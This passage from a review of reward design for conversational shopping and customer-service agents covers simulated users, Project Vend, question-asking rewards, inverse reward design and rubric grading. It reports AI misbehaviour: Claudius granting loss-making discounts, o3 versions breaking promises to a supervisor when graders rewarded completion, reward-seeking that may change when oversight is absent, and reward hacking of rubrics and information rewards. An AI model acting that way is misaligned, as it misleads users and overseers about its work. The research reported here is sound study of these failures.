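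| Credit for each turn | Conversation score | Average result, 8B model | Average result, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every turn | Discounted sum | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Own and later rewards | Discounted sum | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Rescaled turn reward | Discounted sum | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Same for every turn | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

The discounted sum beat the plain sum on average for both model sizes, and it worked best when every turn got the same credit. However, TravelGym supplied 471 of the 1,010 test cases, so it makes up nearly half of the average. In TauGym, the 8B model did best with the plain sum, which was the worst choice overall.

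Training helped less in the environments kept for testing. Under the best method, the 4B model's score rose from 0.14 to 0.51 in TravelGym, one of the training environments. In the test environments, it guessed 25 of 41 answers correctly in TelepathyGym, up from 20, and answered 108 of 125 questions in SearchGym, up from 107. Its score in IntentionGym, the test closest to a vague shopping request, rose from 1.74 to 1.81. When each turn was credited with its own reward and later ones, the 4B model did worse in both IntentionGym and TelepathyGym than it had before training. Some of the gains may not come from the rewards, because each model first learned to imitate successful GPT-4o conversations from the five training environments.

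Qian and colleagues conclude that a single way of assigning credit to turns is unlikely to work for every task. The rescaled reward gives an insightful question and an irrelevant one the same 0.5 if neither earned any reward before rescaling, and the discounted reward undervalues a crucial question asked early. The researchers suggest that useful signals may have to be specific to each environment. The training method therefore transferred better than the turn rewards, which they had to write separately for each task.

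### Restaurants, hotels and electronics

Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, makes a similar argument about commerce. The constraints in food delivery, hotel booking and electronics are "structurally distinct", so systems that serve shopping agents need designs suited to each. The paper doesn't spell out the differences, but some are clear. A meal has to come from a kitchen that is open now and close enough to deliver it hot. A hotel room has to be free on every night of the stay. A laptop is usually in stock for months, so the buyer can spend time comparing specifications. Because these constraints differ in kind, an agent can't turn one set into another by changing the weights.

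Sun also warns about using data from one task for another. Researchers sometimes evaluate systems meant to help people buy things using clicks on videos or news, which may reflect curiosity or an eye-catching picture. A reward trained on those clicks might favour the laptop with the most striking photograph.

A more general reward might break "good recommendation" into parts that apply to many services. *RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with data from Meituan, a Chinese platform for local services. Its relevance data covers dining, lifestyle, shopping, tourism, accommodation and healthcare. A single checklist for all six covers item category, any named business, location, rating, price, available times and type of user. Unlike the MACS formula, it would take into account that a hotel was 50 minutes away.

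The benchmark also tests whether a model that is good at one part of the job is good at the others. The table compares two general-purpose models with separate models that Zeng and colleagues trained, one for each kind of judgment.

| Judgment | GPT-4.1 | LongCat-Flash-Chat | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the answer follow instructions? | 55.5% | 64.8% | 72.7% |
| Is it factually consistent? | 63.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
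| Is the item relevant to the request? | 79.3% | 73.2% | 89.4% |
| Which item will the user prefer? | 42.5% | 62.5% | 86.8% |
| Will the user respond to the list? | 39.3% | 46.5% | 77.8% |

GPT-4.1 was the best of the general-purpose models at judging relevance but poor at predicting what users would do. Its relevance score may be inflated, because GPT-4.1 itself produced most of the relevance labels, guided by 2,000 examples labelled by humans. A developer who tested it only on relevance could wrongly assume it would make a good all-round reward model.

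The accuracy figures for the last question can mislead, because users clicked nothing in 75% of the lists in the data. If the test set had the same mix, a model that always predicted no click would be right 75% of the time. A better measure is how often a model scores a successful list above an unsuccessful one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 49.3% of the time and the specialised model 81.5%. The specialised model had learned something about these users that a general model couldn't work out from their profiles and requests.

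Zeng and colleagues use gates to combine the judgments in a reward. An answer that breaks the required format or contains a factual inconsistency gets zero. Otherwise it is scored for relevance, and the user's predicted response counts only if relevance is above a threshold. A laptop recommendation with an invented battery life would get zero, however likely the traveller was to buy. The check for invented facts would also be useful for hotels if it had reliable information about them. The predictor of users' responses is less likely to work for other tasks, because it learned from Meituan's own customers.

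These scores show that skill at one kind of judgment doesn't guarantee skill at another. Because they pool the six service categories, they don't show how a reward model trained only on restaurants would score hotels.

### A helpful assistant in charge of a shop

The objective can change even when a request sounds like earlier ones. In an example from Sun, a user tells an agent to buy a reliable laptop for work. The agent buys the cheapest machine with decent average reviews and ignores the user's unstated preferences about weight, looks and brand. Average reviews might work as a proxy for general satisfaction, but they are a poor measure of reliability if most buyers wrote them within a week of purchase.

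Project Vend involved a bigger change of objective. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its training had rewarded it for being a helpful assistant, but to make a profit, a shopkeeper also has to refuse some requests.

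Claudius lost money. Customers persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and it gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold some at a loss. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount because 99% of Claudius's customers were staff, and it called this an excellent point. It announced a plan to scrap discount codes but was offering them again within days.

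Anthropic speculates that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests, including for discounts. The company suggests stronger instructions as a quick fix and, in the longer term, reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions.

The explanation fits the discounts well, but it doesn't fit every mistake. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. An agent that was simply too eager to please would have ordered it. Anthropic attributes many of the faults to poor tools and instructions, and it had no version of Claude without the helpfulness training for comparison.

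Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) update describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records and compare suppliers in a web browser. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request one of the most useful changes. Nobody had trained the models to run a shop, so better tools and instructions can make up for some of the mismatch between training and task.

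Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, which probably explains why it shared many of its weaknesses. Restricting discounts and giveaways seems to have led to more refunds and credits, though some refunds may have been justified.

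After the second phase, Anthropic still suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, and said the models made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Employees almost persuaded the two agents to sign an onion futures contract, which US law forbids, and convinced Claudius that they had elected a colleague as its chief executive. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so the fall in discounts doesn't measure the effect of the new setup alone.

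Project Vend is a case study rather than a test of one reward against another, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together and never trained Claudius on profit. Such training might have stopped Claudius from selling cubes at a loss, but it could also have made it less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a bargaining model for profit, it got better deals but became less honest.

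### Simulated customers and real ones

A reward can also stop working when the users change, even if the domain and objective stay the same. This matters for every result from simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models as customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The customer-service agent was always GPT-5.2.

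Each simulator received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembled people, averaged over six parts. Four cover behaviour: the customer's style, how much information they give, how they clarify and how they react to errors. The other two measure whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the simulator's ratings match people's ratings. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

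The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely expressed real frustration. One might provide a name, email address, order number and date in the first message, whereas a person would write that they need help with a return.

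The agent's job was usually easier with simulated customers than with people. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. An agent trained with cooperative simulators might earn a high reward without learning to ask for missing information, a skill it would need when someone asks only for "a good-value laptop".

Simulators also rated the agent differently from real people. GPT-5.1 rated it as human-like, and as something it would use again, far more often than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who used GPT-5.1's ratings as a reward would be training on opinions that real customers don't share.

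An objective reward didn't solve this problem. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the company's database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. The disagreement is partly because the score can't distinguish a failed request from one that the agent correctly refused under company policy. The benchmark also contains some known errors. But people can be wrong about success too, so neither measure can simply replace the other. Someone who received a false confirmation, like the couple in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, would have called the conversation a success.

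Telling a simulator to act like a person wasn't enough to make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings. On 50 tasks, some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators either.

Replacing a simulated user with people can make the task easier or harder, depending on who the people are and what they want. Qian and colleagues had five computer science PhD students replace GPT-4o, the simulated user in TelepathyGym. The 4B model's correct guesses rose from 25 to 32 out of 41, because the students gave hints where GPT-4o had answered only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The students treated the task as a shared game, whereas a customer with a cancelled flight might be much less patient.

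### Training with a more realistic user

If simulated users are too cooperative, training with a more difficult one might help an agent cope better with unfamiliar people. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator. They trained it on human conversations, including some in which people had explained why they sent each message. They then rewarded it for reproducing 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as hiding the standard the user will judge the result by, gradually changing the requirements, and giving unhelpful answers to clarifying questions.

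One agent trained in the UserRL environments with the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS playing the user, and another trained the same way with GPT-5.5. Nine other models then played the user in tests across all eight environments, including the three not used in training.

| User during training | Average score with nine new user models |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.10 |
| MIMESIS | 29.54 |
| MIMESIS, with coaching | 31.09 |

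The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine models that played the user. Its advantage ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both agents were trained on the same task rewards, so how well an agent generalises can also depend on the simulated user it trains with.

The coaching used information that real users would rarely supply. After each conversation, another model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and wrote a note on how the agent could have answered better. In the note, the model could give the reason an answer went badly, such as that the user cared about battery life, which a numerical reward leaves out. Training then favoured the parts of the agent's answer that became more likely once the note was available. The finished agent worked without notes, and it too did better with all nine user models.

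All nine new users were language models, so this experiment doesn't show that the agent would do better with people. Phan and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5, acting as a customer-service agent, succeeded with 63.6% of real users and with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by leading models. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that measurement, part of the gap could come from comparing a newer agent with an older one.

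### Honesty beyond the training shop

Some effects of a reward carry over to very different tasks. Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B only on their simulated shops, one with immediate ratings (RLHF) and the other with ratings given after a simulated outcome (RLHS). They then tested both on TrustLLM, a general benchmark with no shopping in it.

| TrustLLM measure | Before training | After RLHF | After RLHS |
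|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination tests, average (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to reveal private information (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Revealing private information, two measures (lower is better) | 0.13 and 0.19 | 0.16 and 0.23 | 0.09 and 0.18 |

Training with hindsight improved the results in every row, while training on immediate ratings made them all slightly worse. The chatbots had not been trained to keep secrets, so the reward seems to have changed more than their sales advice. Perhaps a model that learns to say when a product table has no information about a feature also becomes less likely to make things up in other tasks.

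RLHF lowered the average score on the hallucination tests by only 0.01, and scores on two of the four tests rose by 0.01. The table has no margins of error, so differences this small could be due to chance. RLHS showed a clearer gain, with scores rising from 0.41 to 0.52 for answering questions and from 0.42 to 0.51 for summaries, although scores on the other two tests barely changed.

TrustLLM measures honesty and privacy rather than the quality of advice. A chatbot could describe hotels honestly and still pick the wrong one because it had learned to compare products by price.

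### Models that attend to the grader

Training can also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a test program or a reward model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking, which a model can do out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering how the grader works. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

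Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader and the user want the same thing. If both want an honest answer, a model that cares about the user will give the same answer as one that attends only to the grader. Prompting the model to choose between the user's preference and the grader's is unreliable, because capable models may recognise the test. In one example, a model chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

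The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They wrote artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. The other learned the reverse. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

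grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader rewards them − share using comprehensions when the grader rewards for-loops

A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always followed the user would have a gap of −100. Using two copies matters because documents about comprehensions could make any model use them more often, just by mentioning them. This would affect both copies, so it should largely cancel out.

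Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more obedient in general.

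A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't complete the task without that tool. One set of documents described graders as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
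|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the belief that graders reward honesty accounted for most of the difference. It could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap on the coding-style question was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary model. Learning to cheat had apparently made it more responsive to graders even on harmless style choices. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat changed much less, which fit Redwood's view that it had learned cheating less thoroughly.

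These results come from unreleased versions of o3 and from models trained to misbehave. The rise in reward-seeking also varied between tests, and none of the tests involved shopping or satisfaction scores. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but they don't show how common it is among agents in use.

If a shopping agent became reward-seeking, tests of transfer could be misleading. UserRL's three unfamiliar environments all had a grader, so an agent that had learned to work out what each grader rewarded would appear to generalise well. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model may behave differently when no grader is present, or when it no longer expects oversight to matter. They also doubt that training on a wider range of tasks would fix this, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can earn the same reward on all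 of them. Adding hotels and restaurants to a laptop-shopping agent's training could teach it which answers earn five stars in each category, without making it any more likely to aim for purchases that turn out well.

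## Tests of other ways to set the reward

Training on more tasks doesn't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. Lowering the weight on users' reactions, as Meta did with hearts, limits the damage, but the reward still measures the wrong thing. Researchers have also tried getting more information from the user, treating the written reward as a clue to the real goal, rewriting the simulated user during training, and grading answers against explicit criteria.

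### Rewarding questions that change what the agent does

An agent can clarify a vague goal by asking the user questions. Ordinary training only weakly encourages this, because it gives the whole conversation one score, so a good question gets the same score as a bad purchase that follows it. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards each question by how much the reply changes the agent's next action.

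After a conversation, the method computes how probable the model finds the action it took next, such as a search. It then replaces the user's reply with the text "No information found" and computes the probability again:

information reward = average over the tokens of the next action of [ln P(token, reply shown) − ln P(token, reply hidden)]

A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the agent asks about the traveller's budget, is told "$600" and searches for laptops under $600. If each token of that search has a probability of 0.5 with the reply and 0.1 without it, the reward for the question is ln 5, or about 1.6. If the reply doesn't change the probability of the next search, the reward is 0.

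The agent's total reward is the reward for the final result plus a weighted information reward. The weight is highest when all attempts at the same task get the same result, because the result then gives the agent nothing to learn from, and it shrinks as the results differ more. Early in training, between 31% and 42% of the groups of attempts had identical results on two benchmarks, and more than 76% did on a third.

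Kong and colleagues tested the method on UserRL's eight environments, on customer-service tasks, and on ColBench, where a user holds back the requirements for a program. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it beat the best competing training method in seven of the eight environments. In IntentionGym, where requests are vague, it scored 1.89, only slightly above the 1.83 from UserRL's method. In ColBench, the share of hidden tests passed rose from 44% to 53%.

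Rewarding information can't replace rewarding the final result. Training on the information reward alone cut the model's average score from 0.455 to 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267. Kong and colleagues also prove that an agent can't reliably identify a hidden goal without earning a minimum amount of this reward, though reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee success. If eight goals are equally likely and the agent must pick the right one 90% of the time, the minimum is about 1.56 per conversation.

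An agent could game the reward by asking broad questions that draw out long, irrelevant replies. Kong and colleagues checked the tenth of turns with the highest information reward and found that 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic ones. When they removed the adjustable weight, generic questions became much more common. Another weakness is that the formula measures change rather than improvement, and a traveller's mistaken guess about their budget can change the next search as much as a correct figure. An agent might also raise its reward by repeating the user's reply, since "So your budget is $600" is much more probable once "$600" is in the model's context.

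### When a question costs more than it is worth

The information reward also has no penalty for taking up the user's time. The earlier example of the traveller helps show when a question is worth that time. The traveller would gain $210 by buying laptop P for $790, or $150 by buying laptop Q for $550. If their limit is $600, they can't buy P, so they gain nothing from it, but they still gain $150 from Q.

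If half of all travellers have the limit, an agent that doesn't ask should recommend Q, for a gain of $150. Recommending P would bring an average of only $105. An agent that asks about the budget can recommend P to those who can afford it and Q to the rest:

0.5 × $210 + 0.5 × $150 = $180

The question is therefore worth $30. If only one traveller in ten can afford P, it is worth $6, because the answer rarely changes the recommendation. Its value peaks at about $43, when 71% can afford P and the two laptops are equally good guesses.

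In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rate each question an agent asks the user for readability, from 0 to 20, and for value, from 0 to 10. A question has high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools.

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − readability / 20) + (1 − value / 10)

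A clear and necessary question places a burden of about 1 unit on the user, and a confusing and pointless one up to 3. If a traveller would pay $10 to avoid one unit, a well-written budget question is worth asking when half of travellers have the budget limit, but not when only one in ten can afford P.

Zhang and colleagues then capped the number of questions that eight models could ask in shopping and customer-service tasks. Simulated users held back details until the model asked for them. The models averaged 49.4 reward points out of 100 with no cap.

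| Maximum questions | Reduction in attention cost | Reward points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Questions after the third added about 1.8 points per unit of burden on the user, so a cap of three suits users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of it. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%. The models differed greatly in their skill at asking questions. In telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

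In the shopping tasks, asking too little was the larger problem. The simulated shoppers held back an average of 7.1 requirements, and the agents uncovered only 31.1% of them even without a cap. Zhang and colleagues also had the agent review each question against its notes before asking. This removed many pointless questions, but in the shopping tasks the agent sometimes mistook options on a product page for the shopper's preferences, so it didn't ask.

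An agent could get around a cap by packing several questions into one message, which counts as one interruption, although the readability score penalises this. A cap would also limit the kind of stalling that Cursor saw in Composer, but an agent that can't ask may guess instead. The study trained no agents, so it doesn't show which of these habits training would produce. It did test its measure of user effort by having two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of their non-tied judgments, they found the conversation with the higher calculated effort more tiring.

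### Treating the written reward as evidence

Some gaps in a reward appear only when the agent meets something its designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. The method has four steps:

1. Record the written reward and the environment the designer had in mind.
2. Work out how an agent following that reward would behave there.
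3. Score this behaviour under many possible true rewards. A possible reward becomes more plausible if the behaviour does well on it, compared with what other written rewards would have produced.
4. In a new environment, choose a plan that takes all the plausible rewards into account.

The third step assumes that designers usually write rewards that work in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour)

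A higher β means more trust in the designer. If a designer tests a reward on a catalogue of new laptops, any weight on "refurbished" would lead to the same choices, so the test gives no evidence about that weight. An ordinary agent would treat the missing weight as zero, while this agent remains uncertain about it.

The experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass, and the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the written reward didn't cover. A robot that followed the reward literally might drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design treated the reward as unreliable there and usually went around.

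A harder version gave the robot only raw sensor readings, with no label for lava. The method still helped, but both robots did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier with labels only for dirt, grass and targets. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make the robot careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average over the plausible rewards is the same as following one average reward. They made their robot cautious by having it choose the plan with the best worst case across those rewards. Satisfaction scores can produce the same caution unintentionally.

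Take laptop A, worth 6 for certain, and refurbished laptop B, worth 8.4 on average. Suppose three adjustments for "refurbished" are equally plausible:

| Adjustment for "refurbished" | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 6 | 8.4 |
| +1 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Average | 6 | 7.4 |
| Worst case | 6 | 4.4 |

Under worst-case planning, the agent picks A. If the true adjustment is −4, perhaps because the traveller's employer won't support refurbished machines, this leaves the traveller 1.6 better off. If it is zero, the traveller is 2.4 worse off. Caution therefore makes most sense when a mistake would be severe or irreversible, such as a non-refundable booking in the wrong city, and less sense when the shop offers free returns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava.

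The agent's choice also depends on the reference point it compares each option with. If it measures gains and losses relative to A, B's worst case is −1.6, so it stays with A. If it measures them relative to B, A's worst case is −3.4, so it stays with B. A developer who made the familiar laptop the reference point would build in a preference for it.

When the agent is uncertain, it is often better for it to ask the designer, and according to the paper, such follow-up questions are likely to be important. If the agent could learn the true adjustment before choosing, the average value would rise from 7.4 to 7.9.

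Inverse reward design offers little protection against overclaiming, because it assumes that the written reward worked well in the original environment. If a chatbot had learned to make false claims in its training shop because it was rewarded for immediate ratings, the method would treat that behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted.

### Changing the simulated user during training

An agent trained with a fixed simulated user can learn habits that work only with that user. In *EAU* (environment, agent and user), Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change the training setup as the agent learns. Only the agent is trained by reinforcement learning. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 5 by default, reads the conversations and training statistics and edits the environment and the simulated user.

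The coding agent can, for example, stop the simulated user from revealing an answer too early, add a reward for partial progress, or repair a faulty tool. It can also mix two kinds of simulated user, a language model that talks naturally and a set of written rules that always responds the same way. It makes many of these changes while training continues and keeps notes for later runs.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B.

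| Test | UserRL | InfoPO | EAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | 0.538 | 0.589 | 0.615 |
| IntentionGym (not used in training) | 1.732 | 1.862 | 2.023 |
| TelepathyGym (not used in training) | 0.520 | 0.542 | 0.512 |
| ColBench, tasks completed | 34.2% | 43.9% | 60.0% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 13.8% | 18.0% | 21.5% |

GPT-4o-mini played the user in these tests, whereas EAU's default training user was a fine-tuned Llama model. The gains held with one different simulated user, although the coding agent could replace the training user. Transfer to new tasks was mixed. EAU did clearly better in IntentionGym and slightly worse in TelepathyGym, where it trailed InfoPO by about one correct guess in 41.

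Changing the user probably explains only part of the improvement. In a separate ColBench test, mixing in the rule-based user raised completion from 20.0% to 21.3%, which is within the variation between evaluations. A coding agent without the rule-based user or detailed instructions reached 20.7%. The full system's 60.0% may be due more to its changes to rewards and settings. EAU also had up to five training runs, and Cai and colleagues did not match total computing power across methods.

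A coding agent that controls both the user and the reward could raise the training score by making either easier to satisfy. In a shop, for example, it might write a simulated customer who accepts any confident answer. Cai and colleagues kept the final tests fixed and hid their results from the coding agent, so easier training alone couldn't raise the reported scores. But none of the tests measured whether a satisfied customer had been misled.

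The best evidence from people comes from a different study, in which each simulated user stayed fixed. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model told to act like a person, and another had learned from messages that real people sent to chatbots. In the main experiment with people, 283 participants did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

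Training the assistant with a model role-playing the user raised its score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people preferred the resulting assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time.

Phan and colleagues found a similar advantage for simulators that learn from people. In their customer-service test, the agent's success rate with simulators trained for the purpose was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real users. With general-purpose models as simulators, the gap was at least 14.9 points, and some models made the task too easy while others made it too hard. The evidence is therefore stronger for learning from real conversations than for editing the user during training. However, Suh and colleagues' participants judged replies immediately, so an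 assistant that made appealing false claims might also have won.

### Grading against written criteria

A rubric for laptop advice might give points for stating the battery life, comparing prices and explaining the return policy. A grader, usually another language model, checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. E-GenRM's judge, which writes criteria, agreed with experts on most test decisions, but agreement on ordinary answers doesn't show how well a rubric measures quality when an agent is trained to score well on it.

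Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with a panel of three leading models. At each checkpoint, they counted how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the grader all three panel models rejected.

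| Subject | Wrongly credited, weak grader | Wrongly credited, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, treating something unstated as stated, and accepting a related but different point. For example, a grader might credit an answer about a laptop with "gives the battery life and its source" when the answer gives no source. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake, but only about a seventh as many.

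A better grader can't enforce a criterion that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel of models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

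The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% went to correctness or avoiding faults. Training on such rubrics could encourage a shopping agent to overclaim, for example by mentioning battery life, weight and warranty in every answer while taking less care to get the figures right.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring some criteria at random at each training step. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on some steps, while a generally better answer still scores well. They compared the training grader's scores with those of a stronger model. The table gives the stronger model's scores for Qwen3-8B.

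| Subject | Highest score, all criteria | Late in training, all criteria | Late in training, about half ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Ignoring some criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In the medical runs, ignoring 60% of them worked slightly less well than using them all, probably because too much of the rubric was missing. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse still, with a late score of 27.0.

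Stopping at the peak would have beaten all of these late scores, but the training grader's score kept rising, so it didn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a possible signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how much lower a probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. When this gap stops closing, the model has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. It can't be used to detect a missing criterion, though, because the panel's score depends on the same rubric.

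Other fixes change the rubric or how its parts combine. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse while the total score rose. They compared answers with each other on each aspect separately, so that an aspect with many criteria couldn't dominate, and used overall preferences to find missing aspects. Both changes improved results in chat, science and medicine. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faulty rubrics before training. In a shop, such repairs would need to add penalties for false claims and give the grader reliable product data to check claims against.

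### How these methods compare with hindsight ratings

Hindsight ratings, the remedy tested in RLHS, differ from all of these methods because they use information about what happened after the advice. A question can reveal the traveller's budget, and a rubric can require the answer to include a battery figure, but neither shows whether the battery lasted.

| Method | Overclaiming | Caution | Poor transfer | Evidence from people |
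|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding or limiting questions | No direct effect | Could help if the agent asks about risk | Modest gains in unfamiliar simulated tasks | Annotators judged how tiring conversations were |
| Inverse reward design | No direct effect | Increases it on purpose | Helped with unfamiliar terrain in a grid world | None |
| Editing the simulated user (EAU) | Not measured | Not measured | Mixed results in unfamiliar tasks | None for EAU itself |
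| Rubrics | Can help if the grader can check facts | Can help if better options earn more | New tasks may need new criteria | A live shopping test of E-GenRM, but none of the fixes for gaming |
| Hindsight ratings | Large reduction in simulated shops | Depends on the rating scale | Some gains in honesty outside shopping | 200 people in a role-playing study |

None of these experiments compared its method with hindsight ratings on the same task, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods. Hindsight ratings have the most direct evidence of reducing overclaiming, but collecting them from real buyers is slow. Outcomes can be simulated instead, but judging them takes a clear requirement. When a request is vague, asking the user questions could supply part of that requirement.

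Asking questions could also make up for the bias of hindsight ratings towards cautious recommendations. Rewarding a thumbs-up given after three months still favours laptop A, because A never disappoints. If the agent first asked whether the traveller could tolerate a one-in-five chance of trouble, and training then rewarded the laptop's value to that traveller, recommending B would earn more reward whenever B suited them better, though the agent would still need a reason to mention B.
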